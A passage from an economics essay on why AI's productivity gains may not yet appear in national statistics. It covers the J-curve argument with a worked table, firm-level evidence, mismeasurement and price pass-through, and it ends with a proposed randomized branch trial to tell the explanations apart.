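A firm that buys an AI model usually has to reorganise its records, retrain its staff and change who does what. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this work is an investment that national accounts mostly leave out. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, falling while firms are investing and rising once the investment increases their output.

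Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each make 10 units a day. For two years, it moves ten of them to redesigning the work. The remaining workers produce 10.5 units each in the second of those years, and everyone produces 11 once the redesign is complete. The table values the redesign at the output those ten workers would otherwise have made:

| Year | Units made | Value of the redesign work | Total | Measured productivity growth | Growth counting the redesign |
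|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | | |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | −10.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 945 | 105 | 1,050 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 | 16.4% | 4.8% |

In the third year, measured growth is correct even though statisticians still miss a tenth of the firm's output, because the error in growth comes from changes in the missing share. In the fourth year, measured growth is overstated, and growth accounting attributes the payoff to total factor productivity, as it does with unrecorded software. To lower measured national growth by half a percentage point two years running, uncounted investment would have to rise by about half a percent of GDP in the first year and by as much again in the second.

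There is some evidence of this pattern inside firms. *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) summarises a study by McElheran and colleagues, who found that American manufacturers' productivity fell at first after they adopted AI and rose later. Their survey covered AI use up to 2021, before ChatGPT. They also found that factories with higher productivity in 2019 were less likely to use AI two years later. Simply comparing users with non-users could therefore make AI look harmful merely because less productive factories adopted it first.

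Brynjolfsson thinks the United States has reached the rising part of the curve. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase". Carollo and colleagues' finding about the timing of the pickup counts against this view. The theory is also too easy to fit to national data, since slow productivity growth can be read as a sign of investment and fast growth as a sign of harvest. A proper test needs a separate record of how much staff time firms spend on the changeover.

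### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest explanation for the weak national figures is that the gains are still small or too recent, and this is nearly enough to explain them without the others. Most firms in *Firm Data on AI* had noticed no effect, and in the American spending data described earlier, the median firm paid only about $16 per employee a month for AI. If this explanation is right, productivity should rise first where people use AI heavily, then elsewhere as use spreads. If heavy users still produce no more per hour after several years with good models, time alone won't raise productivity.

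Official statistics may also miss gains, for example when a law firm drafts a contract in half the time but statisticians measure its output in hours. If so, the number of contracts drafted, benefit claims processed or customer problems solved per hour would rise much faster than official productivity in the same industries. That gap would also have to be growing to hide a rise in productivity growth, just as it would to explain the slowdown after 2004.

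When a firm keeps a productivity gain as profit, that alone does not remove the gain from measured productivity. The law firm that charged a fixed fee kept the whole saving, but its measured productivity still doubled when statisticians counted contracts. Profit does matter indirectly, because a firm that keeps its price high sells less than it would if it passed on the saving.

When firms pass AI's cost savings on to customers, managers can be misled about its effect on productivity. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $80 to make. AI reduces the cost to $70, and competition pushes the price down to $90. The firm still earns $20 on each sale, but its revenue per sale falls. A manager might report that AI had brought no benefit, although each product now costs less to make. National productivity figures would include the gain if the price index recorded the lower price.

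How much of their cost savings firms pass on to customers may depend on why they adopt AI. In the model by Firooz and colleagues, when AI gets cheaper, the firms using it lower their prices by less than their marginal costs fall, so the average markup rises. When AI instead becomes easier to adopt, the average markup eventually falls because smaller firms with lower markups start using it too. Firooz and colleagues think cheaper AI fits American data since 2010 better than easier adoption does, though their measure of markups has the accounting problem described earlier.

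Even without a J-curve, adjustment costs can keep firms from using AI at all. MIT FutureTech gives the example of a bank that has to adapt a model to its own data before a chatbot can answer customers. As with the parcel companies' routing system, a small bank may not save enough to recover that fixed cost, even though the AI costs less per question. Firms that do adopt AI also have to find a use for the time it saves. If employees finish a task an hour early and wait for the next one, neither output nor paid hours change.

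Each explanation predicts a different combination of evidence at firms that use AI:

| Explanation | Counted output per hour | Official productivity | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains are small or recent | Up slightly | Up slightly | Larger gains where people use AI more |
| Statistics miss the gains | Up a lot | Little change | Output measured by hours or cost |
| Firms keep the gains | Up | Up | Steady prices and wider margins |
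| Firms pass the gains on | Up | Up if the price index is right | Lower prices and steady margins |
| Adjustment costs delay the gains | Down or flat, then up | Down or flat, then up | Staff time spent on training and redesign |

Experiments on single tasks can't provide the data for this table because they end before prices, margins or staffing can change. A large company could collect most of the evidence by giving AI to randomly chosen branches a year or two before the rest, then recording finished work, hours, prices and AI spending in every branch. It would have to assign AI to whole branches rather than individual workers, since people who share work can pass on both the benefits and the disruption. Such a trial would still not show what happens when every competitor gets the same tools and customers start to expect lower prices.
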